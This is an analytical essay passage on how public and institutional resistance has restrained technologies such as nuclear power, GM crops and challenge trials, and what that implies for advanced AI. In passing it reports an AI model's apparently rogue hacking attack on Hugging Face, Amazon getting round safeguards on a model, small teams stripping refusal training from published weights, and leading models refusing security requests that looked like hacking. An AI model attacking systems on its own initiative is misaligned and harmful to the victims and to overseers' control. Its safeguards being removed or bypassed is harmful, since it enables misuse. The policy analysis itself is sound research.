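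The companies' next actions did not match their promises. In September, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, although its framework has allowed it since April 2025 to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. In November, nine months after dropping its pledge, Anthropic delayed training its next model. It had written in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the policy did not list.

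The assumption that developers will stop was therefore too strong, although they sometimes do when the danger is concrete and the cost is bearable. OpenAI could afford to withhold one model because it was still selling GPT-6 Astra. A developer that withholds a model from customers can still use it internally.

Supporters of voluntary policies can point out that the old one pushed Anthropic to build filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons, and that the company has kept them. In place of the pledge, it now publishes reports on its models' risks every three to six months. But Anthropic mostly reviews its own work, and outside review is required only in narrow circumstances. Its employees, the most likely source of pressure on its leaders, also get a little less information than they did in February. Since July, the company has had to show the complete reports to only 200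 of them, while the rest of its regular staff see a version with some passages removed.

### Safeguards inside published models

A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can repair a faulty safeguard or cut off a user. It can do neither once it publishes the weights, so some developers first train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Bernardi and colleagues report that small teams have cheaply removed such training from published models, and Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, considers safeguards of this kind inherently unstable.

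Supporters of open release reply that some newer safeguards are harder to undo, such as making a model forget dangerous knowledge instead of teaching it to refuse. They add that published weights let outsiders examine a model and prevent a few companies from controlling the technology. These benefits are real, but nobody can recall a published model if its safeguards fail.

The better argument for all these barriers is that even a partial one delays the spread of a dangerous ability. Bernardi and colleagues want society to use that time to adapt, so that the ability does less harm once it spreads. For example, companies can train their staff to recognise fraudulent messages, and governments can build spare capacity into power and water systems. Such measures reduce harm no matter who obtains the model, but they also take time. If open models are only three months behind closed ones, a hospital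 that needs a year to replace its old software will be exposed for nine months.

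## What made resistance strong or weak

Three governments gave up atmospheric nuclear tests after years of public alarm, and GM food largely disappeared from European shops. The longest halt that a leading AI developer announced in 2026 was about six weeks. These technologies differ in many ways, so comparing them cannot prove which difference mattered most, but it can rule out some explanations. The table omits mirror bacteria because nobody can make them yet.

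| Technology | Developers | Who could capture its value | Chokepoints | Visibility to outsiders | Warning events | Duration of restraint | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | Governments | Governments | None | High | Castle Bravo | Nearly 3 years, then for good in three countries | To underground tests |
| Biological weapons | Governments | Armies, but they saw little use for them | None | Very low | Sheep deaths in Utah, Sverdlovsk | US: since 1969. Soviet Union: none for about 20 years | Soviet work stayed hidden |
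| Gain-of-function research | Universities, public laboratories | Few people, beyond researchers' careers | Federal grants | Partial | Laboratory lapses, COVID-19 (cause disputed) | 3 years from 2014, and again since 2025 | Possible, to private funders |
| Nuclear power | Utilities, manufacturers | Utilities, though the public gained the cleaner air | Licences, courts, local emergency plans | High | Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | About 35 years in the US | To coal, gas and imported power |
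| Recombinant DNA | University scientists | Nobody yet in 1974 | Grants | High among colleagues | None | 7 months, then rules | None known |
| Edited embryos | University scientists, then start-ups | Start-ups, perhaps | Trial permits | Low | He Jiankui's announcement | 3 years, and again since 2019 | Start-ups looking abroad |
| GM crops in Europe | Companies | Seed companies, some farmers | Supermarkets, EU approval | High, since tests detect most of them | None from the crops themselves | About 5 years for approvals, far longer for planting | Research to the US, crops imported as feed |
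| Solar geoengineering | Universities, then start-ups | Hardly anyone acting alone | Funders, launch sites, city permits | High if announced, low for small balloons | None | Since 2011 for most university tests | To start-ups and a British agency |
| Advanced AI | Companies | The same companies | Chips, data-centre sites | Low inside companies | The Hugging Face attack | Days to weeks | Data centres to other sites |

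### Who controls the chokepoint

Chokepoints mattered most when the people who controlled them lost little by refusing. British supermarkets could buy other soya, and the funder of the Norfolk balloon test had plenty of other projects to fund. AI chip makers would lose more by refusing, because they earn more when AI companies build more. Only a government can easily use their chokepoint to restrict AI companies. Local councils are somewhere in between, because rejecting a data centre loses them tax revenue but pleases the voters who live beside the site. This helps to explain why opponents of AI have done best with local councils.

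Regulators are another group that can refuse a technology at little risk to themselves. Korzekwa, who drew lessons for AI Impacts from three case studies, finds it impressive that officials can hold back technologies worth many billions of dollars. He thinks this is partly because, as with nuclear power, people blame regulators for bad approvals but not for bad refusals, though he doesn't know whether anybody designed the system that way. Regulators therefore have a steady reason to say no, whether or not a technology is dangerous.

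Korzekwa also thinks social norms are strongest when they support a rule that people can see being broken. Most people cannot judge a reactor's design, but they would be appalled if a company built a reactor without a licence. Such a rule is harder to write for AI, because a data centre training a new model may look much like one updating a search engine. Norms also tend to be local, as the difference between France and Italy over nuclear power shows. Scientists' norms spread further because their communities cross borders, and this gives them unusual influence while a field is young. By 2023 AI was no longer young in this sense, because many people had already built careers in it.

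Whether restraint can last among rivals seems to depend on how easily they can detect violations, as the contrast between atmospheric nuclear tests and Soviet biological weapons suggests. Warning events explain less than one might expect. Resistance to recombinant DNA, GM crops and solar geoengineering grew without an accident in any of those fields, and the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk did not stop the Soviet programme.

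### Harrison's estimates of the effect of protest

Harrison has tried to quantify the effect of protest, defined here to include open letters and lobbying by campaign groups. Each estimate is the probability of an outcome with the protests minus its probability without them.

| Outcome | Effect of protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Britain's tighter emissions targets in 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, Harvard's balloon experiment | 30–60 |
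| Europe's moratorium on GM crops | 30–50 |
| President Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze in the 1980s | 20–40 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, the Norfolk balloon test | 10–30 |
| Germany's exit from nuclear power | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs in the late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Kazakhstan's surrender of its nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Nuclear treaties that followed the freeze campaign | 5–15 |
| Sweden's abandonment of its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |
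| Stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |

These are one author's judgements, mostly made after two to four hours of reading per case, though Harrison had studied the GM protests for longer. The definition first published subtracted the probability of the outcome without protests from 100 per cent. Harrison changed it after a reader, Jobst Heitzig, pointed out that an outcome is not certain just because it eventually happened. If a ban had a 40 per cent chance without protests and a 60 per cent chance with them, the protests added 20 percentage points, but the original formula would give 60.

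Harrison's estimates of protest's influence are highest for decisions that one university or government could make alone, and lower when many governments have to agree. Harrison credits protest with up to 25 points for national bans on CFCs but at most 10 for the later international rules. Harrison also gives the freeze campaign more credit for changing Reagan's position than for the treaties. This pattern is discouraging for anyone who hopes protest will produce a worldwide agreement on AI, though it may reflect Harrison's assumptions as much as the history.

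Kazakhstan offers stronger evidence of protest's effect than the estimate beside its name suggests. In 1989 a movement led by the poet Olzhas Suleimenov forced the Soviet authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 nuclear tests they had planned there that year, and the test site closed two years later. Harrison gives protest a smaller role in the later decision to give up the nuclear weapons, because American diplomacy and money also pushed the new government to do so.

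### How many people were really tempted

The value at stake in Korzekwa's cases ranged from hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars. For comparison, the world spends about $2 trillion a year on defence. But he doubts that anyone in a position to act was strongly tempted, because most of the benefit would have gone to other people. For example, a utility that replaces coal with nuclear power saves lives, but it cannot charge people for the cleaner air they breathe.

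This doubt makes some long periods of restraint less impressive, notably those on germ weapons and solar geoengineering. Nuclear power and GM crops are better tests because companies clearly wanted to proceed, and both cases show that resistance can defeat a strong commercial interest. According to Harrison, energy companies stood to gain about €73 billion in extra profit from Germany's 2010 decision to extend its reactors' lives, but the government reversed it the next year. Monsanto spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign and still lost the supermarkets' support.

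The temptation to develop AI is also stronger than in many of the cases where a technology was abandoned. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) suggests that states and companies found it easier to hold back when a technology needed long development with an uncertain reward and no profitable product along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. These conditions are weak or missing in AI, where several companies compete and can sell each new model while they work on the next. Korzekwa likewise expects developers to capture more of AI's value than anyone could capture from nuclear power or geoengineering.

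### Human challenge trials

Korzekwa's remaining case is resistance to human challenge trials, which could save lives. In these trials, researchers give volunteers an experimental vaccine and then deliberately expose them to the disease. A challenge trial can finish in about two months with far fewer people than an ordinary trial, which has to wait until enough of its thousands of participants happen to catch the disease.

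AI Impacts' *vaccine challenge trials* (2023) traces today's caution to past abuses. From 1954 to 1971, for example, researchers conducted hepatitis trials on mentally disabled children at the Willowbrook School in New York. Congress responded to this and other scandals in 1974 with a law that created institutional review boards, which decide whether medical research is ethical. A board doesn't have to justify a refusal, and researchers cannot appeal. Boards seldom share the credit for a discovery but risk disgrace if they approve a trial that goes wrong.

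When COVID-19 arrived, 38,000 people in 166 countries volunteered for challenge trials. The first trial's results came out only in March 2022, more than a year after the first vaccines were in use. AI Impacts estimates that faster trials could have brought vaccines two months sooner. By spreading total American deaths evenly over 25 months, it calculates that this would have saved 90,000 to 110,000 American lives. When it instead compares death rates before and after the vaccine, it gets about 20,000.

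The estimated saving of two months is doubtful. AI Impacts assumes that researchers could have finished preparing by July 2020, when the main trials of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines began. But it also reports that preparation usually takes 12 to 18 months, and at least 8, because researchers have to produce the virus to a medical standard and find a safe dose. To be ready by July, they would have had to start by November 2019, before anyone had identified the disease. A team that started in January 2020 would have been ready in September at the earliest and finished in November, just as the ordinary trials were producing their results.

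AI Impacts also considers a quicker plan, in which volunteers would have caught the virus directly from sick people. It thinks this might have saved six months, but calls the estimate very speculative. The plan would have meant ignoring medical ethics.

Abo, Jamrozik and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic and scientific contributions of human challenge trials for vaccine development*, agree that the ordinary trials overtook the challenge trials. The virus was spreading so widely that participants soon caught it naturally, and governments had removed many of the usual obstacles. Challenge trials can also mislead, because they are small and usually involve healthy adults. One flu vaccine appeared 60 per cent effective in a challenge trial of 22 people and 2 per cent effective in a later one of 118.

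Still, the method has a good safety record. Abo and colleagues cite a review of 187 studies from 1980 to 2021, in which more than 10,000 volunteers had 23 serious adverse events, such as a stay in hospital. No volunteer died or suffered permanent harm. This does not prove that infecting people with a new virus would have been equally safe, particularly before doctors had a reliable treatment. Undark's *Mixed Lessons from Intentionally Infecting People with Covid-19* (2025) reports that sceptics still doubt the benefits justify the risks.

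The public was not the main obstacle to COVID-19 challenge trials. In *Public attitudes to a human challenge study with SARS-CoV-2*, 69 per cent of British respondents agreed that such a study should take place. *Broad cross-national public support for accelerated COVID-19 vaccine trial designs* (2021) surveyed 5,920 people in eight places, and 75 per cent preferred a challenge trial to an ordinary one. In *Ethical acceptability of human challenge trials*, Elsey, Manheim and colleagues (2024) point out that the 2021 survey presented the faster vaccine as certain. They described the risks and uncertainties more neutrally to 1,500 Americans and still found substantial support, though one of the researchers belonged to a group that campaigns for these trials.

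Review boards were therefore cautious about something that most people, when asked, would have allowed. Congress had created the boards in response to a real danger, but their incentives to refuse remained after researchers had become much more careful. Resistance that matches the danger at first can stop matching it, because institutions change more slowly than the risks they were set up to control.

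### Does resistance follow danger?

The other cases also suggest that resistance is a poor guide to how dangerous a technology is. Strong movements opposed German reactors and GM soya, which appear to have been fairly safe, while the Soviet anthrax programme met no public opposition.

People seem to resist most when they can picture the harm and blame someone for it. A participant in the discussion of *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* adds that people react more strongly to sudden deaths, and to deaths that could happen to anyone, than to slow ones. These features make a danger frightening, but they are a poor guide to how many people it will kill.

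Nuclear fallout is the best example of resistance following danger, because scientists could measure the fallout and parents did not have to rely on imagination or official reassurance. For resistance to follow danger in other fields, somebody outside the industry probably has to be able to measure the danger and publish the result.

### Would an AI disaster bring severe restrictions?

The same essay predicts that an AI disaster would nearly shut down AI research if the public could clearly blame a company. Its main precedent is Three Mile Island, an accident that caused no confirmed deaths but, according to the essay, let activists make new American reactors unaffordable. It also predicts a response like the one to the September 11 attacks, with new agencies, bigger budgets and some serious mistakes.

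Three Mile Island is a weaker precedent than it sounds, because American reactor building was already in decline before the accident. The accident gave more power to a movement and a regulator that already existed. An AI disaster might occur without a comparably developed movement or regulator in place.

People who discussed the essay raised other objections. Experts might disagree for a year about whether an AI or human hackers had caused the disaster, and by then the public would have lost interest. Congress might accidentally ban useful safety research, and researchers might then treat obeying the law as proof that their work was safe. A domestic ban on AI also does little about a dangerous system built abroad, whereas a country can prevent meltdowns on its own soil by refusing to build reactors. One participant accepted that a large disaster would bring strong rules, but thought small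 disasters were more likely and would not.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was small. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that some security experts had thought politicians would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI". But Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, quickly demanded mandatory safety tests. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, doubted that the attack alone would bring regulation but thought such incidents were adding up.

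Hugging Face used a Chinese open model to defend itself because the leading American models refused requests that looked like hacking. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, concluded that defenders need models without such restrictions. But Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, expected governments to restrict open models.

OpenAI did not ask for regulation at the time. A week after the company admitted responsibility for the attack, Sam Altman was in Washington pressing for a speedy release of the model involved, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Lawfare argues that OpenAI used its apology to advertise how capable its systems were, though Lawfare says it does not think the company staged the attack.

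The American government had already intervened more forcefully in June, though no accident had prompted it. When Amazon found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model, the government responded with export controls that forced Anthropic to disable Fable and the more powerful Mythos for everyone, including its own staff. The government lifted the controls two weeks later, after Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards. Officials who believe a model is dangerous may therefore act before a disaster, at least when they already have a legal power they can use.

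The essay is about a disaster on the scale of a pandemic, so the attack does not refute it. But the attack does suggest that a warning event mostly strengthens people who have already decided what it means. Harrison similarly notes that campaigners on GM crops had been organising since the 1980s and so were ready for the food scares of the late 1990s. If groups begin to organise only after an accident, others will probably have explained it first.

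### When one violation is enough

Even strong resistance may fail if the harm needs only one person to ignore it. Suppose 100 actors are able to build a forbidden technology, and each independently complies with probability 0.99. The chance that all of them comply is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

On average, one of the 100 actors breaks the rule. If the harm adds up, as with pollution, and each actor would contribute an equal share, the rule still prevents 99 per cent of it. If a single actor can cause the whole harm, there is a 63 per cent chance that someone will.

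Technologies differ in how much partial resistance helps, a difference Korzekwa calls "tolerance for failure." To someone worried about nuclear waste, two plants are about twice as bad as one, so stopping most plants achieves most of the goal. Fallout is similar, which is why the 1963 treaty could clean up most of the air even though France and China kept testing. But if one powerful AI system could endanger the world, he argues, resistance as successful as the campaign against nuclear power would still not be enough. The same is true of a pathogen that spreads from person to person.

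Reducing the number of capable actors helps more than persuading everyone to be slightly more careful. If 100 actors each comply with probability 0.99, that probability would have to rise to 0.9999 for a 99 per cent chance that all of them comply, a hundredfold cut in each actor's risk of a violation. With only five actors at 0.99, the chance that all comply is about 95 per cent. A chokepoint that keeps most actors from trying can therefore protect people even if it changes nobody's mind.

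The calculation treats the decisions as independent, but they rarely are. If all 100 fear the same inspector, they will probably all comply while he is competent, and many may cheat once they learn that he isn't. Rivalry can also turn one violation into several, because a company that sees a competitor break the rule has less reason to keep it.

### Which campaigns people study

The cases that people study are useful for learning how resistance succeeds, but they give a distorted picture of how often it does because of how researchers chose them. Harrison looked for examples in which protest might have made a difference, and AI Impacts looked for technologies that people had resisted.

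Resistance can look much more effective than it was when historians cover successes more often than failures. If 10 of 100 campaigns against new technologies succeed, and historians write about all 10 successes but only 9 of the 90 failures, a reader will conclude that campaigns win about half the time instead of one time in ten.

Some successful campaigns are also overlooked. Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, after the government had spent more than $1 billion and over 30 environmental, labour and consumer groups had lobbied against it. The project also had severe technical problems and rising costs, so people can easily conclude now that it would have failed without the opposition. Campaigns that win quickly may also get less attention than those that lose for decades. Maas, who wrote the Verfassungsblog essay, has collected about 160 possible cases in which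 people delayed or abandoned a technology, but the reasons in many of them still need research.

Harrison mentions a survey that found Western governments cancelled 61 of their automated systems, such as fraud-detection software, between 2011 and 2020. The survey shows that officials do abandon software under pressure, but calculating a success rate would also require a count of the systems that survived similar protests. A better study would list every technology that met organised opposition in a particular year and follow them all, including those whose opponents gave up.

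## How surprises defeat containment plans

Back-pressure can guard only against dangers that people have noticed, so even a complete list of campaigns would leave out the others. The Marshall Islanders petitioned the United Nations seven weeks after the Castle Bravo nuclear test, when the fallout had already landed on them.

Stronger resistance does not prevent harm from dangers that people fail to notice. Suppose the dangers they do notice account for half of all the harm a technology might do. If their resistance prevents 80 per cent of that half, it prevents 40 per cent of the total. Perfect resistance would still prevent only 50 per cent.

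Resistance can sometimes stop a danger nobody has identified, if the rules require evidence of safety up front. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, held up approval of the sedative thalidomide because she found the manufacturer's safety data inadequate. Doctors discovered only in late 1961 that the drug caused severe birth defects. But the delay helped because the harm became obvious in other countries first. Waiting for news from abroad would not have kept Americans safe from a danger that spreads across borders.

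### Who could have seen it coming

A development can surprise the authors of a plan even though other people know about it.

| Kind of surprise | Example | Who could have known beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden property of nature | The lithium-7 in Castle Bravo's fuel added to the explosion | Nobody, without more research |
| Fall in cost | DeepSeek matched leading AI models with much less computing power | Anyone who followed the trend |
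| Actor outside the norm | He Jiankui started pregnancies with edited embryos | Several colleagues |
| Concealment | The Soviet Union hid a weapons programme behind a civilian enterprise | The people who worked there |
| New method outside the legal category | Breeders began editing genes, which Europe's 2001 law had not anticipated | Biologists, from about 2012 |
| Political reversal | President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI | Voters, since his party had promised it |

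Planners can prepare for most of these surprises by protecting employees who report violations, welcoming defectors, following prices and asking what the opposition party intends to do. None of these measures would have helped with the lithium. Nielsen uses the term "Castle Bravo problem" for cases like this, where a dangerous possibility exists in nature and people understand it too late.

### Von Neumann's warning

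In *Can we survive technology?*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1955) gave a general reason to expect surprises to become more dangerous. He had worked on the hydrogen bomb and was a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission when he published the essay, fifteen months after Castle Bravo.

He argued that the industrial revolution had depended on room to expand as a safety factor. Human habits and reaction times changed little, so people mostly used faster machines and communications to operate over larger areas rather than to do the same things in less time. New territory and larger political units absorbed the resulting tensions. By 1955 the area a technology could affect was approaching the size of the Earth, leaving no room to expand.

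In war, the loss of room also left less time to respond. It was said that an admiral in the First World War could lose the British Empire in an afternoon, but navies then were fairly safe from sudden inventions. Von Neumann feared that by his time even a minor advance in nuclear weapons could decide a war before the other side devised a countermeasure.

He did not think anyone could solve this by permitting only safe technologies, because useful and harmful techniques are too closely related. In a passage that Nielsen quotes, he adds that most first guesses about how technology will change society are wrong. One of his own forecasts turned out to be partly wrong. He expected a decade of large-scale industrial effort to make nuclear reactors far more economical. American reactor costs did fall until the late 1960s, but then rose sevenfold.

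Von Neumann's remedy was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", made with patience, flexibility and intelligence. This is good advice when a danger grows slowly enough to let people correct their mistakes, but much less useful if a single mistake could be irreversible.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Nobody can put a ball back, because a technology can't be uninvented. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

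Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and later research showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. If a government had then closed every physics department, the expelled students would have tried to guess why. Bostrom thinks governments could probably have found the political will to confiscate the materials once bombs had destroyed a few cities. Back-pressure would have been strong by then, but many people would still have had glass and batteries at home.

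Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, countries cannot reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

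A technology could devastate civilisation in several ways, and public resistance would help more with some than with others. States might gain a strong incentive to strike first, or millions of people might each profit from doing a little damage that adds up. Citizens can see the resulting arms race or pollution and demand action, though they may not get it. Public resistance would help less against a weapon that anyone can make, because the few who want to use it can ignore everyone else's disapproval. It would help least against a technology with a hidden risk, because everyone involved would mistakenly think the risk worth taking, even if they cooperated perfectly.

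Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to use an easily made weapon might reduce the risk from it by only 5 or 10 per cent. The reason is that nobody knows, even to within a factor of ten, how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose 10,000 people would use the weapon, and the number needed is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range between 1 and 10,000. Devastation is then certain. If moral disapproval reduces the 10,000 to 5,000, the chance of devastation is still

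log 5,000 ÷ log 10,000 ≈ 0.92

### Recipes for ruin

Nielsen calls instructions "recipes for ruin" if they are simple and cheap to follow and would let an individual or a small group do catastrophic damage. He imagines asking an all-knowing oracle whether a bright teenager with $10,000 and a month to spare could destroy the world without arousing suspicion. People's instinctive answers vary greatly and seem to influence how seriously they take the risk from advanced AI. In Nielsen's experience, physicists and chemists have a better sense than economists of what matter might do. He thinks someone will probably discover such a recipe one day if research continues under present institutions.

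Nielsen argues that chance has tried only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas scientists who understand a material can search for the dangerous ones on purpose. He is answering the common objection that if ordinary matter could do something so terrible, it would already have happened by chance.

He illustrates this with an imaginary planet in his notes on Bostrom's paper. Its air is carbon dioxide, which smothers ordinary fires, and its sand is magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. The inhabitants have never seen a fire. If their chemists learned to produce a little oxygen and an intense spark, they could set the sand alight. The burning magnesium would be hot enough to break down the carbon dioxide, releasing more oxygen, and the fire would spread across the planet. None of the inhabitants would campaign against fire, because the danger would seem absurd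 until somebody understood enough chemistry to cause it.

The example shows that such a danger is possible, but not that one is likely on Earth. Whether a discovery would be ruinous also depends on luck and on what people have already built. A germ that devastates one population may do little harm to an immune one. Nielsen therefore prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is, since the answer can change with technology and institutions.

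### Why it is hard to warn people in advance

Nielsen gives three reasons why it is hard to make a strong case for such dangers, which he calls persuasion paradoxes.

The most convincing evidence that a recipe for ruin exists would be the recipe itself. In 1974 the writer John McPhee quoted Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, as saying he knew a method of making a bomb that was so simple he did not want to describe it. That hint led at least two people to work out plausible designs, though as far as anyone knows nobody built them. Responsible people therefore keep their warnings vague, which makes them easy for critics to dismiss.

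If a warning does persuade people to remove the danger, the person who gave it can look like an alarmist afterwards.

The remaining difficulty is that people worried about what an AI far more intelligent than humans might discover cannot give the examples that would best support their worry. If a person can describe a path to disaster in detail, finding it did not require superhuman intelligence.

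Nielsen points out that these obstacles exist whether or not the danger is real. The lack of a convincing public argument is therefore only weak evidence of safety. It isn't evidence of danger either, because someone with no argument can claim to be withholding one out of caution. This is a particular problem for back-pressure, since campaigners need something definite to show the public.

### Objections

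Many disasters that people feared did not happen. Von Neumann thought that the tensions of 1955 would have led to war in any earlier century, but the superpowers did not fight each other. Nielsen grew up worrying about the population bomb, acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer, and later decided that pessimists often assume a problem has no solution because they do not know of one.

But these fears faded for different reasons. Population growth slowed as people moved to cities and used birth control, and farmers produced more food. Governments reduced acid rain by making power plants emit less sulphur, and they protected the ozone layer by treaty. Back-pressure worked in these last two cases, so they do not show that the original fears were groundless. Scientists could also measure both problems while there was still time to act.

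In a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson writes that he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs, computers or anything else. This is a fair challenge to people who say the danger is already rising, but less of one to Bostrom, because a black ball might not affect the statistics until someone used it. Hanson also worries that rules designed for extreme and unlikely cases will work badly in ordinary ones.

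Nielsen thinks the best sceptical reply is that societies usually deal with problems as they appear. He accepts that for every case like asbestos or leaded petrol, there are thousands of inventions whose early problems existing institutions largely solved. But solving such problems takes time, and experts do not always see a sudden change coming. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

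Surprises can also improve safety. Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries became cheap much faster than Nielsen had expected, which made climate change easier to limit. Recombinant DNA turned out to be less dangerous than the scientists at Asilomar had feared. Planners who count only bad surprises will therefore be too pessimistic on average. But a good surprise that comes after an irreversible disaster does not help the victims, so good surprises may not make up for bad ones.

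The most serious objection is that an argument from unknown dangers could be used to forbid anything. Vaccine research might lead to a fatal discovery, but abandoning it might leave people without a vaccine they later need. Bostrom accepts that halting all technological development would be a catastrophe. The argument is useful only if it helps people choose where to be careful. Bostrom suggests that hidden risks deserve more attention when a technology creates conditions that have never existed before. Two other reasonable criteria are whether the product can spread by itself and whether anyone could remove it afterwards. By all three standards, a mirror bacterium is far more worrying than a new kind of bicycle brake.

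### Five assumptions that are each 90 per cent likely

The arithmetic that weakened the five-premise argument for back-pressure also applies to containment plans. Suppose a plan needs five assumptions to hold, each has a 90 per cent chance of holding, and they are independent. The chance that all five hold is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

If those are the odds for one decade and they are the same for the next, the plan has about a 35 per cent chance of lasting 20 years.

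In practice, assumptions about a technology are rarely independent. A race between AI companies, for example, could tempt developers to cut safety tests and governments to overlook it. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a race, and that each assumption then holds with probability 0.6. Without a race, each holds with probability 0.975. The overall chance for each assumption is still 90 per cent, but the chance that all five hold is now

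0.2 × 0.6⁵ + 0.8 × 0.975⁵ ≈ 0.72

The plan does better because the failures tend to occur together, which leaves more cases with no failure at all. Backups do worse when failures occur together. If the five assumptions describe separate safeguards, any one of which would prevent a disaster, the public is in danger only when all five fail, and failures that occur together make that more likely.

| How the failures are related | Chance that all five hold | Chance that all five fail |
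|---|---|---|
| Two never happen together | 50% | 0 |
| Independent | 59% | 0.001% |
| More likely in a race | 72% | 0.2% |
| Always happen together | 90% | 10% |

A possible race therefore makes the failure of all five backups about 200 times as likely as if they failed independently. A sixth safeguard will add little if the same race would defeat it too. Planners would gain more from one that still works during a race, such as an inspector the competing companies do not pay.

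These figures also leave out assumptions the planners did not know they were making. Castle Bravo's designers could not have assigned a 90 per cent probability to lithium-7 being inert, because they had not thought to doubt it.

### Plans that tolerate surprise

Since nobody can list every assumption, a good plan should limit the damage when an unlisted one fails. The simplest way is a wide safety margin, which protects people whatever the cause of the error, as long as the error is in the quantity the planners allowed for. For example, extra distance from the bomb protected Castle Bravo's aircrews when the blast was unexpectedly large. But margins quickly become burdensome. Doubling the radius of an evacuation zone quadruples its area, and if a limit on computing power is set far below the level that seems dangerous, the rules will cover many harmless projects.

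Staged testing means starting small and continuing only if the results are good. It works for dangers that grow gradually, but some dangers appear only above a threshold. Nielsen describes the Hiroshima bomb as two inert pieces of material, each small enough for a person to carry, that exploded when brought together fast enough. Testing either piece alone would not have caused an explosion.

Testing in stages also takes time that rivals may not allow. Bostrom imagines that scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had found a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would burn the whole atmosphere, and needed ten more years to settle the question. They would have wanted to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would build the bomb first.

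Permission that officials can withdraw is useful when they learn of a danger after approving a technology. A licence might expire every two years unless the developer shows that nothing has gone wrong. But investors will demand a higher return if the developer may lose its permit, and changes to the rules during construction helped to make American reactors unaffordable. Withdrawing permission also works only if the technology can still be stopped. A regulator can close a factory, but it cannot recall published AI models or an organism that is reproducing in the wild. Suddenly halting solar geoengineering could itself be dangerous.

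### Monitoring and the surveillance problem

Monitoring helps people discover sooner that an assumption has failed. This matters most for anything that multiplies. If the number of infected people or computers doubles every week, a ten-week delay makes the problem about a thousand times larger.

The cost depends on how much the authorities need to watch. For a weapon that anyone can make, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software checks the recordings and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can dispatch the police. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of the world's output. If the software wrongly flagged one wearer in 10,000 each day, officers would have to examine about 800,000 innocent people. The system would not stop a government that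 wanted to use the weapon.

A more serious drawback is that surveillance gives watchers power over the people they watch. Bostrom says little about this because he considers the drawbacks well known. Nielsen considers it central, because a system that relies on trustworthy officials can become a tool of dictatorship when the officials change. He hopes that technical design can limit what the watchers learn. A company that makes DNA to order might use encryption to check for dangerous sequences without reading the rest of a customer's order. Nuclear inspectors might verify a warhead without learning how it works. He thinks nobody yet knows how to make surveillance in general safe in this way.

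Surveillance would also meet back-pressure. The public can easily picture everyone wearing a camera around their neck, but the danger this is meant to prevent may be secret or unknown. People might therefore resist surveillance more strongly than the dangerous technology.

### Societal adaptation

Societal adaptation means preparing to withstand the spread of a capability instead of trying to prevent it. Bernardi and colleagues recommend this approach for AI and group the measures by whether they avoid harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage.

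In one of their examples, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a weapons manufacturer's staff into revealing secrets. The company can make harmful use harder by hiding its employees' contact details. It can defend itself by letting very few people see the most sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval. If the criminal still succeeds, false documents planted among the real ones make the stolen material less valuable to a foreign buyer. None of these measures requires control over the AI model, so they work even if the criminal has a model that no regulator knew about.

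Fire is Nielsen's model for this approach. People build with materials that resist burning, install alarms and keep fire brigades ready so that most fires stay small, rather than trying to design a match that can light only a stove. The United States spent more than $300 billion on fire safety in 2014, or over $900 for each American, even though people have understood the danger of fire for thousands of years.

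Adaptation to an unfamiliar danger is harder to finance. Everyone shares the benefits, so a company that pays for them gets back only a small part, and voters may not want to pay for protection against something they have never seen. Nielsen suggests taxing AI companies for the harms their products impose on others, similar to a carbon tax. He also wants people to work out ambitious proposals now, because a disaster could suddenly make them politically possible. Some preparations are worthwhile even if the danger never appears. A hospital with spare beds and its own electricity supply can cope better with a flood, a cyberattack or a new disease, and its managers don't have to predict which will come.

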